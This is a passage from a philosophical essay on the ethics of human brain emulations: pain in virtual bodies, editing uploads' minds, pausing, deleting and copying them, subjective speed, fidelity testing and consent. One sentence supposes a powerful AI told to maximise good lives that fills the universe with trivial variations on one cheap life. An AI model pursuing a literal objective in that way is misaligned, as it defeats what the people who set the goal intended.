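Pain protects a living hand by making its owner pull it away from a hot stove and then rest it while it heals. The digital people Karnofsky describes would have virtual hands, which a virtual stove can't burn unless somebody programs it to. A robot's hand can break, but a painless warning might protect it well enough, and the operator can replace the hand. The usual justification for pain therefore doesn't apply in a simulated world where nothing can be injured, and it is much weaker for a robot.

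The operator could prevent pain in the virtual body or in the emulated brain. If he programs the virtual skin never to send the signals of a burn, the woman's brain stays as it was, and she is like someone who happens never to burn herself. If he alters the brain so that it can't feel pain, as Sandberg's virtual painkillers would do for a mouse, he changes her. She may have enjoyed the ache at the end of a long run, and she would lose that. Nobody knows whether she would still wince when other people were hurt. People born unable to feel pain are a poor guide, because she would remember decades of it.

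Turning off signals from the skin may not be enough to prevent pain. Some amputees have severe pain in the limb they have lost. *Pandora's Box* lists several possible explanations, including changes in the cut nerves and overactivity in the spinal cord. A copy that included the spinal cord might reproduce that overactivity, and an upload with no body could conceivably feel pain all over. She would be safer with a complete virtual body that sent the ordinary signals of a comfortable body than with nerves that sent no signals.

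A painless body would not end all suffering, because it would not cure grief or loneliness. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Alan Jasanoff asks how a virtual mind freed from biological suffering could escape the virtual equivalents of that suffering.

The most cautious arrangement would keep warmth, effort and mild hunger, leave out signals of severe pain, and let the woman allow stronger pain if she wanted to. Leaving out signals is safer than altering her brain, because the operator can easily restore a missing signal but may be unable to restore a capacity he has removed.

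### Editing the mind instead

Simulating a body takes computing power, so an operator might prefer to leave it out. He could give the woman only a camera, a microphone and a voice, and fix the signals that would normally come from inside her body at values he chose. He could also edit her to be content, perhaps by lifting her mood, deleting her wish for a body, or removing the brain maps that would give her phantom arms.

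Such an edit is not outrageous if we see it as medicine. We don't object when a woman who has lost the use of her legs takes antidepressants. The happy people with locked-in syndrome may have adapted over years by changing what they valued, and an edit might make the same change in an afternoon. If no body was available and the upload begged for relief, refusing her would be cruel.

Body integrity dysphoria allows a rough comparison between changing minds and changing bodies. In Blom and colleagues' survey, about a third of the people who had tried medication or therapy found it helpful, and antidepressants eased their low mood more than their wish to change their bodies. All seven people who had had an amputation said it helped. On average, they rated how much the condition disrupted their happiness at 1.6 out of 10, compared with 8.2 among the others. This group is very small, and because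 most participants came from websites about the condition, people who regretted surgery may not have taken part. Medication and therapy are also much less precise than editing single connections in an emulated mind. Still, the results give some reason to try giving an upload a body before editing her mind, especially as a body removes nothing from her.

The edit might also be impossible to make cleanly. Linssen and Lemmens argue that no boundary separates the brain's handling of the body from its higher thinking. Even frontal areas involved in planning contain maps laid out like the body or the visual field. Linssen and Lemmens also draw on the theory that abstract ideas develop from bodily ones, as when we say that prices go up or that the past is behind us. That theory concerns how people acquire these ideas, so it does not show that an adult would lose them along with her body. The anatomy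 is a stronger reason for doubt, because an engineer who deleted her sense of having arms might damage something else he did not know was there.

Even a clean edit might remove too much of the person the builders set out to copy. In a survey that Sandberg cites, between 35 and 54 percent of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, memory for facts or mathematical ability, but only 13 percent would enhance their empathy and 9 percent their kindness. They were reluctant to alter what they thought made them who they were. The survey did not ask about bodily desires, which some people would also consider part of who they are. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a researcher at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." Deleting the dead woman's wish to hold her daughter would probably change her more than curing her fear of needles would.

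Consent to such an edit is harder to obtain than consent to an ordinary treatment. Before the scan, she could not know how it would feel to have no body. After she wakes, she may be too distressed to think clearly, and she may have little real choice if the only alternative offered is misery. Her approval after the edit would count for little, because an edit designed to make her content would also make her content with having had it.

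Sandberg gives the example of a health official who notices that disabled people cost money and proposes to cure them all, although some have built their lives and identities around their disabilities and don't want a cure. An operator who edits an upload to save on computing has the same motive. One test is whether he would still recommend the edit if a good body cost nothing. If he wouldn't, he is recommending it to save money rather than to help the upload.

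### Whether an upload would still fear death

Having a body might also bring back the fear of death, which many people would hope to escape by uploading. Linssen and Lemmens argue that much of this fear comes from the body, because illness, pain and ageing remind us that we will die. But a virtual body need not age, and an upload could survive the loss of a robot body. Backups would make death a matter of degree, because someone restored from a year-old copy would lose a year of memories but keep the rest.

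They still expect the fear to persist. An upload would know that somebody else might control the machines she depended on, and that anyone with access could erase her data. Knowing that her chance of death was very small might not comfort her much. They quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought an accident that took 900 years from a man's life would be ten times as absurd, and therefore ten times as threatening, as one that took 90. They also think that any body, however flexible, confines its owner, and that a clumsy one could cause a kind of claustrophobia.

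Their paper is a philosophical argument that assumes emulation works, and it offers little evidence about how uploads would feel. They mention a study in which researchers told volunteers that a university would keep their virtual likenesses in a "digital vault" for generations. The volunteers became so angry when they learned this was untrue that the researchers stopped the study. Perhaps they felt they had lost a kind of immortality, but they may also have been angry about being lied to.

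Linssen and Lemmens suggest that some uploads might find it comforting to keep a self-contained body in the physical world. If the computer running an uploaded woman's mind were inside her robot body, she would be in one place again, as she was when she was alive, but an accident to the robot could destroy her too. If the computer were far away, she would be safer but might feel less secure.

### A need, a preference and the right to choose

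In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a right to modify one's own body, or leave it alone, as one wishes. He derives it from more familiar rights, arguing that a right to life is worth little without freedom to act, that freedom to act is worth little if others control one's body, and that someone who controls her own body may change it. On this view, the operator would have no right to force the woman into a cheaper body or stop her from giving herself wings.

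The right is negative, meaning that others must not interfere but need not help. Sandberg says that if he wants green skin, nobody may prevent him, but nobody has to support him either. This works fairly well for people who already have bodies. An upload wakes with only what somebody has supplied, so a right against interference could still leave her without a body.

Some of Sandberg's critics want a stronger right. Wolbring objects that the negative version of the right favours the most able people and leaves others to rely on altruism. Carrico argues that real consent requires trustworthy information, healthcare and perhaps a guaranteed income. Sandberg replies that this is mostly the old political argument about how society should share its resources, though he accepts that compassion can create a duty to help. But the operator's duty does not depend on settling that argument, because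 the operator created the need by starting the emulation. Similarly, a surgeon who paralyses a patient's breathing for an operation has to provide a ventilator.

People need food because they come to harm without it, whatever they want. By the same standard, an upload needs varied sensory input, some means of acting, and a working substitute for the chemistry that regulates mood. Raspberry-coloured eyes, which Nellie chooses in Kurzweil's story, are a preference. A close resemblance to the old body probably starts as a need, because the brain is adapted to that body, and becomes more of a preference as the upload adjusts. How much the operator must spend depends on whether the upload is asking for a need or a preference, so a duty to provide comfortable hands does not imply a duty to provide a new body every week.

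Sandberg's right also protects people who don't want to change. Respecting it in a living woman requires only leaving her as she is. But starting her upload without a body imposes on her one of the largest changes a person could undergo, so the right is a reason to give her something like the body she had.

She might still turn it down and ask for only a camera and a voice. The operator should let her try that, as long as she can reverse the choice. Editing her desires raises a different problem. In 2013, Sandberg set aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a hard case, and his later chapter concludes that if the right to modify oneself rests on autonomy, it cannot cover changes that undermine autonomy. If the operator dulled her longing for the sea at her request, she could still change her mind. But he should refuse to make her satisfied with whatever he gives her,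 even if she asks, because she could then no longer object to anything he did.

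## Pausing, deleting, copying and speeding up an emulation

An operator who gave the woman a comfortable body and left her desires alone could still do things to her that nobody can do to a living brain. He could pause her model for a year, delete it, run a second copy beside it, or run it a thousand times faster than a brain. None of this has to cause her pain, but whether it harms her depends on what she loses, and sometimes on whether the mind that continues afterwards is still her.

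### Pausing

To pause an emulation, the operator saves the model's current state, meaning every voltage, signal and connection strength, and stops calculating the next state. If the model's activity produces the emulated person's experience, she feels nothing during the pause. When the operator restarts the model, it calculates the next state from the saved one, and she continues from where she stopped, even if she was mid-sentence.

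Any harm from a pause comes from the world going on without her. After a year's pause her daughter is a year older, a sick friend may have died, and the publisher may have given up on her book. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) describes emulated lives without such ties, inside a closed simulated world that nobody outside observes. He finds no reason to think such a life is worth more now than in the distant future, as long as it is certain to run. Pausing that whole world for a century would therefore not harm the people in it. By the same reasoning, a pause harms the woman more the more her life involves people outside the computer. An hour's pause would usually do her very little harm, but it would do her a great deal if her daughter gave birth during it.

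Kent's condition that the life is certain to run would often not be met in practice. During a long pause the company might go bankrupt or the disks might decay, and she could not prevent either. She would lose as much from a pause that never ends as from deletion, except that someone could still decide to restart her.

An upload's consent to being paused matters even when she misses nothing. A doctor who anaesthetised a man for an hour without asking would wrong him, even if he woke up well and had no plans that afternoon. An upload who knew that her operator paused her whenever he liked might also never feel sure what day it was, or that she would get to finish anything.

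*Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) argues that a complete stop is far worse than this, because nobody survives one. An exact replica of a working brain would have its own conscious experience, so a brain's physical make-up does not determine which consciousness it produces. If a brain stops completely and starts again, nothing in its make-up guarantees that the old consciousness will return. The paper concludes that a new one takes its place and that in this sense the person never wakes up, which would mean that an operator who pauses an upload kills her.

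The paper's conclusion goes further than its argument allows. Even if a brain's make-up does not guarantee that the same consciousness returns, it does not follow that a different one replaces it. A restarted brain also has a history that a replica lacks. Surgeons operating on the body's largest artery sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and nobody treats the recovered patient as someone new. This does not refute the paper, since someone new with all the old memories would also claim to be the patient. But the paper's view has a strange result for software. A computer that shares its time among several programs stops and restarts each of them many times a second, and Eon's fly brain ran for only 15 milliseconds before waiting for the body. If every stop ended a consciousness, ordinary running would end thousands of them an hour, and a year's pause would end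 just one more. If short pauses do not end a consciousness, it is hard to see why a long one would.

### Deleting

On the usual account, death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. This explains why a death at 20 is normally a greater loss than a death at 90, and why death can be bad even if it is painless. An upload in a virtual body need not age, so erasing her only copy might take far more from her than a murderer could take from a biological person.

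The same account implies that deleting an upload who faces only distress deprives her of nothing good. But pausing her would end the distress just as quickly and give engineers time to find the fault. An operator who can store her therefore has little excuse for deleting her out of pity, unless she has asked to be deleted and understands that repair is possible.

Backups complicate this. Suppose the operator saves a copy of the woman on Sunday, erases the running model on Wednesday, and starts the copy on Thursday. Someone wakes who remembers everything up to Sunday and takes up her life. At the least, three days of memories are gone. A cyclist who hits her head and forgets three days has lost something similar, and we don't say she has died.

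The philosopher Derek Parfit would probably have agreed with this comparison. In one of his thought experiments, which Kent discusses, a machine scans a man, destroys him and builds replicas of him in two other places. The man can't be identical to both, but Parfit argues that having two successors with one's memories and character cannot be as bad as having none. He thinks it is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters in survival is this psychological continuity, not identity. On his view, the woman loses three days when she is deleted on Wednesday.

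Ray Kurzweil has given a reason to doubt that backups are reassuring. On the *Partisan Review* panel, he imagined being told one morning the good news that the scan had worked and that nobody needed the old, carbon-based Ray Kurzweil any more. He said he might see a flaw in that reasoning. He would wish the new Kurzweil well but would probably envy him, and would see him as "a different person than myself", whose experience had begun to diverge from his own. The woman could say the same on Wednesday about whoever wakes from Sunday's file. She will not live until Thursday, though her successor will have her daughter and her unfinished book.

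Parfit could reply that Kurzweil's attitude is natural but that he would do better to give it up. The dispute may be partly about facts, though. Kent points out that before anyone knew about genes, a careful thinker might have said that when a child's paternity was in doubt, being the father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA then supplied a further fact, which many people care about. Kent thinks a future theory of consciousness might supply a similar fact about personal identity, and might show that a person can have only one successor. Until someone knows better, an operator who erases a running upload because he has a backup is risking her life, and she should be the one to decide whether to take that risk.

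A backup also protects her only if somebody runs it. An old backup gives her a worse future than a recent one, because she would not remember anything that happened after it was made. If she were restored from a ten-year-old copy, for example, she would expect her daughter to still be at school.

Deleting one of several copies is a different case, because copies that have lived apart are not backups of one another. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes a man called Bob whose scan leads to two people, each equally convinced that he lived Bob's earlier life. According to the paper, their different memories can be expected to subtly affect their moods and behaviour, even if the only difference is that one saw a 0 and the other a 1 in otherwise identical experiments. If two copies of the woman ran for a year, one might finish the book while the other spent her evenings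 talking to the sick friend. Erasing the second would destroy a year that the first never lived, and the friend could not get her companion back by contacting the first.

On Parfit's view, the loss from deleting a copy grows as the copies diverge, so it is tiny after a second and large after a year. If each copy is instead a separate person from the start, deleting a one-second-old copy takes away its whole future. The two views differ most over very young copies, and after a year both give strong reasons against deletion.

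### Copies that last an afternoon

Very young copies could be common. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy made up mostly of brain emulations, most of them temporary copies that are deleted after finishing a short task.

Ending such a copy could be like forgetting. Some sedatives leave a patient able to talk during a medical procedure but unable to remember it afterwards, and nobody thinks that a person has died. Similarly, if the woman copies herself at nine in the morning to answer her letters and the operator erases the copy at five, she lacks the memory of that day's work.

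The copy differs from the sedated patient, however, because her thoughts at five have no continuation. His last thoughts in the clinic lead on to his next ones, even if he won't remember them. The woman who goes swimming that evening has not lived through the copy's day. The copy remembers agreeing to the arrangement at nine, but at that point she had as much reason to expect the swim as the letters. If she objects at five, the agreement should not bind her, any more than a patient's signature binds him to an operation he refuses on the way to the theatre.

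Deleting a copy is more like death the more the copy has come to differ from anyone else. If it has only sorted letters for ten minutes, deleting it is close to forgetting those minutes. If it has worked for a month and made friends, much more is lost. In doubtful cases the operator could store the copy instead of erasing it, which normally costs much less than running it and would at least keep open the possibility of waking it later.

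In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect economic pressure to favour replacing minds quickly. A human takes nine months to produce and years to raise, but a copied mind is an adult immediately, so an owner could keep erasing "obsolete" minds and using the same hardware for ones that earn more. The erased minds would have adult mental abilities but would have lived only a short time, even though they could have had long lives. If dying early is a great loss, or is unfair when others live long lives, they would have a strong claim to more time. If death is also bad in itself, apart from the future it takes away, rapid replacement would be even worse because it causes more deaths. A machine that replaced its copy every eight hours would run 1,095 copies in a year, while a single upload could live through the same hours without anyone dying.

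Bringing someone into existence does not give anyone the right to end their life, so an owner cannot justify deleting the copies by arguing that they would never have existed without the job and that eight hours of life is better than none. The same argument would excuse a couple who had a child for some purpose of their own and killed it when they had finished. A better argument is that the copies are not new people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If it is another instance, the 1,095 deletions may amount to one person losing 1,095 afternoons from a long life.

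### Whether a mind that can be restored has a lower status

Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, treats backups as central to the ethics of deletion. He imagines trillions of emulated brains and asks whether it would be acceptable to erase one. He worries that saying yes would be a cruel, "meatist" double standard that favoured flesh over software. He therefore opposes all irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He considers the destruction worse the more valuable they are, the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. From this he concludes that it is wrong to murder, to hunt a species to extinction or to burn the Library of Alexandria.

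Under this rule, courts should treat the deletion of an emulation's last copy as murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the lost one, and the deletion is "at worst like property damage". Living people, however, may be impossible to copy exactly. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson does not think the brain is a quantum computer, but he suggests it might amplify microscopic quantum events enough to affect what a person does. If so, no scan could produce a perfect copy, and every living person would be irreplaceable. He presents this as a conjecture that neuroscience and physics might refute.

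Aaronson's rule does not require anyone to know whether emulations are conscious. He considers this a great advantage, but it is also the source of the rule's main weakness. He says that erasing the last copy is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge and experience, whereas most people think that murder wrongs the victim above all. A hermit whose thoughts interest nobody is as much a victim as a professor, but the rule seems to make killing the professor worse.

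The rule also leaves out suffering. An operator could torment the woman all Wednesday, erase her that night and restore Sunday's copy. Nothing valuable would be missing, and the restored woman would remember none of it. If she was sentient on Wednesday, though, she spent a day in agony, which is more than property damage. Aaronson could add a rule against cruelty, but to apply it he would need to know whether emulations can feel, the question he hoped to avoid.

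The rule would also apply to living people if they could make backups. Aaronson asks whether a climber who makes backups before a dangerous trip and destroys them on his safe return has committed murder, suicide or neither. If the backups still existed, someone who pushed the climber off the mountain would, under this rule, owe him little more than the price of a new body, though the climber would probably disagree.

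Aaronson is right that a backup changes how much a deletion destroys, and so how much harm it does. But a backup cannot alter the woman's moral status, because whether anyone can copy her mind depends on the equipment around it, which could change overnight while her mind stayed the same.

### Whether two identical lives count twice

If the operator runs the woman on two identical machines, each with the same simulated world and the same starting state, the two programs go through the same steps. Both women think the same thought at the same moment. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are two streams of experience (Duplication) or one (Unification). He treats this as a separate question from whether there are two persons.

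He defends Duplication mainly through the consequences of denying it. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to copy it. Torturing a man would also make nothing worse if his exact double was already suffering somewhere else. Cosmologists think the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent any pain, because every pain already exists. Unification also makes a person's experience depend on distant strangers. Your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

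These are good reasons for behaving as if Duplication were true, but they do not explain how a second stream comes about. Kent describes an argument against Duplication that should trouble functionalists in particular. If consciousness depends only on how information is processed, the number of machines processing it should perhaps make no difference. It is also unclear how to count machines, since one could imagine every wire in a computer split lengthwise and claim that there are two computers.

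Bostrom has an answer to the puzzle about wires. He turns one computer into two by treating each of its parts as follows.

1. Current flows along a copper wire as the program runs.
2. He imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire, with no current crossing it.
3. He slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
4. He cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

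There is one stream of experience at the start and, according to Duplication, two at the end. The second stream must begin when the insulation is added, because imagining a plane changes nothing and the last step only separates halves that already work independently. Before the insulation was added, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could respond to different inputs without affecting the other. On this account, there are two minds once they could diverge, even if they never do.

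In a real machine the separation could be partial. An engineer might duplicate single components whose outputs immediately rejoin. This would not create a second mind, because one switch does too little to support an experience. As the separate stretches of processing grew longer, fragments of a second stream of experience would appear. Bostrom also considers insulation that lets signals through at random, and concludes that some such cases contain a fractional number of experiences, such as one and a half. That is hard to picture, and some readers will take it as a reason to doubt the premises.

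The problem could come up without anyone intending to copy a mind. Some computers run the same program on two processors in step and compare the results to catch errors. If Bostrom is right, an operator who did this to make an upload more reliable might double the upload's pain without changing anything she said. The earlier calculation for the emulated mouse, which counted 10,000 painful runs as 10,000 minutes of pain, also depends on Duplication. If the runs were identical and Unification were true, they would contain one minute of pain.

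In Kent's example, Alice and others are 21 and terminally ill, and there is just time to scan their brains. The operator can emulate Alice's future life *N* times or give *N* different people one life each. All the lives would be equally good, and isolated from one another and from the outside world. If each life has value *V*, both choices are worth *NV*, and repeating Alice's life is probably cheaper because it needs only one scan.

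Many people will feel that something is wrong here, and Kent distinguishes two versions of this feeling. Replication futility is the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that it adds less than a different person's life would. Kent can't explain either view by the way we enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first, because nobody in his example is there to grow tired of Alice and she doesn't remember her other lives. Still, he finds it hard to believe that creating a billion identical Alices would be as good as creating a billion different people. He adds that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be little more grateful to learn that other machines would repeat that year exactly. It may also be unfair to give Alice every life and other people none.

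Small differences between the copies should not matter much. If one Alice briefly sees a single point of her visual field in a slightly different shade, her life is worth almost exactly what it was before. Kent expresses this as a condition on the distance *d* between two lives, *L* and *L′*:

d(L, L′) < ε ⟹ |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε)

This means that two sufficiently similar lives have similar values, and the permitted difference in value, δ, shrinks to zero as the lives become identical. Kent wants a further rule for whole populations, on which *N* nearly identical lives are worth little more than *N* identical ones. Without it, a powerful AI system told to maximise the number of good lives might find the one that takes the fewest resources to run and fill the universe with trivial variations on it. He has no formula for how similar is too similar, and he warns that people could use such a formula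 to dehumanise groups they dislike. He thinks that, for practical purposes, we may treat any two people now alive as infinitely far apart.

Kent and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Kent mostly discusses happy lives and Bostrom mostly discusses pain. A universe may gain little from a thousand copies of the same happy life, as a library gains little from a thousand copies of the same novel, but it does not follow that a thousand identical agonies are hardly worse than one. If futility applied to suffering, an operator could torment ten thousand copies of the woman, each seeing a slightly different red, and use Kent's point about small differences to claim that he had done little more harm than by tormenting her once. That conclusion is much harder to accept than anything in Alice's case.

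Treating good and bad lives differently needs a defence. One defence is that nobody misses out if the operator never starts a second happy Alice, but if the operator starts a second Alice in pain, she suffers. People who think we have as much reason to create happiness as to prevent misery will reject this, and they should probably count the happy copies in full too. On either view, the operator should count every copy's pain separately.

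### Speed and subjective time

Shulman and Bostrom note that computer chips have clock speeds millions of times higher than neurons' firing rates, and they consider it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Present models are far slower than that. The simplified human-scale model mentioned earlier ran 120 times slower than a brain. But building a faster computer would require no new understanding of the mind, so once an emulation worked, it might soon run quickly.

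Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that where the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured in subjective time, the time the emulation lives through, rather than clock time. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes their example of an upload who runs a thousand times faster than a brain and watches the physical world through a camera. Everything outside seems a thousand times slower to her, so a coffee cup that falls from a table in 0.4 seconds would seem to take nearly seven minutes to reach the floor.

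Suppose an operator starts running the woman at this speed at ten in the evening, goes home, and returns at six the next morning. A fault in her virtual body leaves her in distress while he is away.

8 hours × 1,000 = 8,000 hours, or about 333 days

If he had started 100 copies, their combined time in distress would be:

333 days × 100 = 33,300 days, or about 91 years

Four days of isolation, enough to make many of the soldiers leave their cubicles, would pass in under six minutes, before he had reached his car. If one of the copies got a message to him and he took a minute to reply, she would wait almost 17 hours for the answer.

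Besides the speed, the figure of 91 years depends on the emulations being sentient and, if all 100 are identical, on Duplication being true. It is also a total across the 100 copies, each of which would suffer for 11 months. Someone who thinks that long, unbroken suffering is worse than the same amount divided among many people would prefer this to one upload suffering for 91 years.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that subjective time is the right measure. He distinguishes how long people believe an experience lasted from how long it felt. A woman who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for her mistake, so if subjective time matters, it must be because of how long the experience feels. He then asks what makes an experience feel long. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take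 five minutes to stop, although it took a few seconds. One explanation is that his thoughts sped up, so events around him seemed slow in comparison. Mogensen argues that if felt duration is only this, it cannot make a pain worse in itself. It is hard to see why a pain should be worse just because the person's other thoughts are moving faster relative to events around them. Faster thinking might make a pain more intense, but that would be a separate reason to care about it.

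This is a good objection to counting the student's few seconds as five minutes, but it is less clear that it applies to the woman. If her virtual world runs as fast as she does, her thoughts match the events around her and time does not feel slow, as Mogensen recognises about minds running at their normal speed. The case for counting 333 days could rest instead on how much she goes through. She has 333 days' worth of thoughts, sleepless nights and pleas for help, while the student had only a few seconds' worth of fear. Mogensen would probably reject this argument, since he also rejects one for subjective time that appeals to digital reproductions of experiences.

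Measuring her distress by the clock also has odd results. An operator could reduce a year of torment to less than nine hours by buying a faster processor, even though she would think and feel all the same things. On the machine that runs 120 times slower than a brain, an hour's headache would count as five days of pain. A computer can also run a program slowly by pausing briefly after each step. If she feels nothing while paused, the pauses should not make her headache any worse. Anyone who measures by the clock has to say that her pain continues through these short pauses, and then explain why it would not continue through a pause of a year.

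The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between objective and subjective duration as an open question. The operator does not need to settle it before going home. If he gives subjective time only a 10% chance of being the right measure and clock time a 90% chance, the expected length of the woman's distress is about 34 days.

At a thousand times normal speed, an hour's visit from her daughter would last nearly six weeks for her, most of it spent waiting for the next word, so she would have to slow down to have a conversation. She should be able to choose her own speed where the hardware allows it. Whatever speed she runs at, somebody has to notice if she is in trouble, but no person could react quickly enough at a thousand times normal speed. The operator would need software to detect signs of distress and pause her until he could find out what was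 wrong.

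## Creating, testing and employing emulations

The first human emulations would probably be faulty. Builders would have to guess how most of the neurons behave, run the model, and correct the guesses that turned out wrong. Engineers improve most machines this way and can keep people out of danger during tests, but a faulty emulation might itself be someone who is confused, frightened or in pain.

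### How a model could go wrong

Some errors would come from the scan. When people checked a map of a fruit fly larva's brain by hand, they found signs that it was missing some connections. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) warns that similar omissions in a person's scan could erase or distort memories, because the brain probably stores memories in its connections. For example, an upload might wake with no memory of her marriage.

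The calculation would introduce other errors. A computer calculates the model brain's state at separate moments. If the steps between them are too long, neurons begin to fire in unison when real ones would not. Halving the step typically doubles the computing required, so an operator short of money has a reason to leave it too long. Linssen and Koene think cheap emulations could make people prone to mental disorders, including some that do not exist in nature. Running the model for a long time at low accuracy might also damage it.

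An emulation that is wrong about nearly everything probably feels nothing, and a perfect one would feel about as well as the original person. The danger is that an emulation between these extremes could be accurate enough to feel but still have errors that make it unwell. Builders who improved their emulations gradually would have to pass through this range and might not know when they had entered it.

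An upload might also be unable to say that anything was wrong. If the error was in the neurons that control speech, she could be in agony while the operator saw only noise. He would probably conclude that the run had failed, change a few settings and try again. Kate Bainbridge's doctors made a similar mistake when they left her without sedation. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) cites several philosophers who fear that researchers could unknowingly cause suffering on an enormous scale in this way. Among them, Thomas Metzinger wants to ban research on artificial consciousness, while John Basl proposes milder precautions.

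*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates how long the confused stage could last with a fictional company, OpenMind, which builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before it is coherent. The example is not meant as a forecast. An upload of one person should need much less correction, because its connections, unlike Emma's, once worked together in a living brain. But even a thousandth of Emma's early history would amount to thousands of years of brain activity.

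### What a fidelity test does to its subject

Linssen and Koene propose that builders choose between designs by measuring fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation corresponds to the original person. Some of their tests compare the model's neurons with those in a real brain on how often they fire, how much they fire together and how they respond to a stimulus.

Other tests compare the emulation's behaviour with the original person's. In the N-back test, the subject watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, she sees the word "red" printed in green and must name the ink colour. Testers could also ask about private memories or examine her in her own profession. The emulation's results should match the original person's even where that person does poorly, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have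 dyslexia too.

To compare designs, though, the builders have to run them. Linssen and Koene note that it would be easy to run versions of a model with different settings. Suppose the builders try four lengths of time step, three levels of numerical precision and five levels of detail in each neuron, and the tests last three hours:

4 × 3 × 5 = 60 versions

60 × 3 hours = 180 hours

The builders would expect most of the 60 versions to be worse than the best one, because they would be comparing them to find out how much detail they can leave out. If emulations can feel, the builders would be creating dozens of people with deliberate impairments to learn which impairments matter.

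A high score on a fidelity test would not show that an upload was well, because an accurate upload of a woman who was severely depressed when she died would be depressed too. A low score would not show that an upload felt nothing, since one that could not speak or move would fail every behavioural test however much pain she was in. Linssen and Koene accept that even thorough testing would not be enough to establish fidelity, and they consider using test results to decide moral status a grave matter. If operators did so, the most badly damaged uploads could be the first to lose protection, though they would keep it under Sandberg's principle of assuming the most.

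Linssen and Koene suggest giving an uploaded person the first tests immediately after the upload starts, before her new life changes her personality and goals. But she may have just learned that she died. No hospital would give a patient a three-hour examination as she woke from an anaesthetic, and the uploaded person's distress could also distort her scores.

A different order of testing would reduce the risk. Builders could first test pieces of the model too small to have a mind, then run the whole brain for half a second of subjective time, which would limit any pain to that half second. Nobody can yet interpret neural spikes in general, so these tests would not reveal misery directly, but they could catch gross errors before the upload had to live with them for long. Once the upload could answer questions, the testers should first ask her how she feels.

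The people testing an emulation for suffering would also have to want an honest answer. Bradley and Saad point out that a company has a commercial reason to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not it prevents the suffering itself. An engineer told to reduce complaints could do it by making the upload less able to complain.

### Whose agreement counts

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a way to choose the first person to upload that borrows from astronaut selection. The research team would recruit volunteers aged 21 to 65 from all over the world and test their personalities. The finalists would live with the team for as long as the project could afford, so that they understood what they were agreeing to and had time to withdraw. The team's staff and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer.

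Feygin and colleagues want the person uploaded to be happy, kind and averse to conflict, mainly to protect everyone else from an upload that might become far more intelligent than we are. But an upload that avoids conflict may also find it harder to refuse an operator's demands, which could leave it more exposed to harm.

Most of these safeguards protect the person before the scan. If the scan destroys her brain, the upload has to live with the result. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would have to honour a contract it had no part in signing, and whether researchers could ethically end it if it stopped working on their project. They leave both questions open.

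The earlier agreement should not bind the upload to continue, whether or not she is the person who signed it. If she is, she did agree, but volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw at any time. Courts in many countries also will not order an employee back to work, although they may make her pay compensation. If she is a new person, somebody else signed the contract, even though she remembers signing it, and one adult cannot sign away another's freedom.

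A person's agreement to be uploaded still matters because it is evidence of how the upload will feel when she wakes. A woman who wanted to be uploaded will probably be less distressed than one who was scanned against her wishes, though even she may change her mind after a week without feeling her heart beat.

Feygin and colleagues also suggest that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research on people, would arguably cover research on an upload, because the upload would be identifiable human data. This classification could protect the wrong person. Researchers ask patients for permission to use their data, so they would ask the donor, even though they would need the upload's own permission if she is a research subject.

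A donor who survives the scan might come to regret that another mind knows her secrets and her family's, and want the emulation turned off. Feygin and colleagues foresee that ethical rules might prevent this. Such rules would be right if the emulation has anything like her moral status, because a wish for privacy does not justify killing someone.

An upload who found existence itself unbearable could not escape it by refusing to work. Linssen and Koene imagine that such an upload could ask her operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. They expect operators to differ on whether to allow it. Without some way to end her suffering, an upload who did not age could suffer far longer than any patient, which is a strong reason to give her one.

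Her request might also be a symptom of a fault that engineers could repair, so the operator should pause her first and delete her only if repair fails or she still wants to be deleted when she can think clearly. The operator should consider separately whether to destroy her backups, because a version saved before the fault began, and run on a corrected model, might be glad to be alive.

### People who hope to wake up

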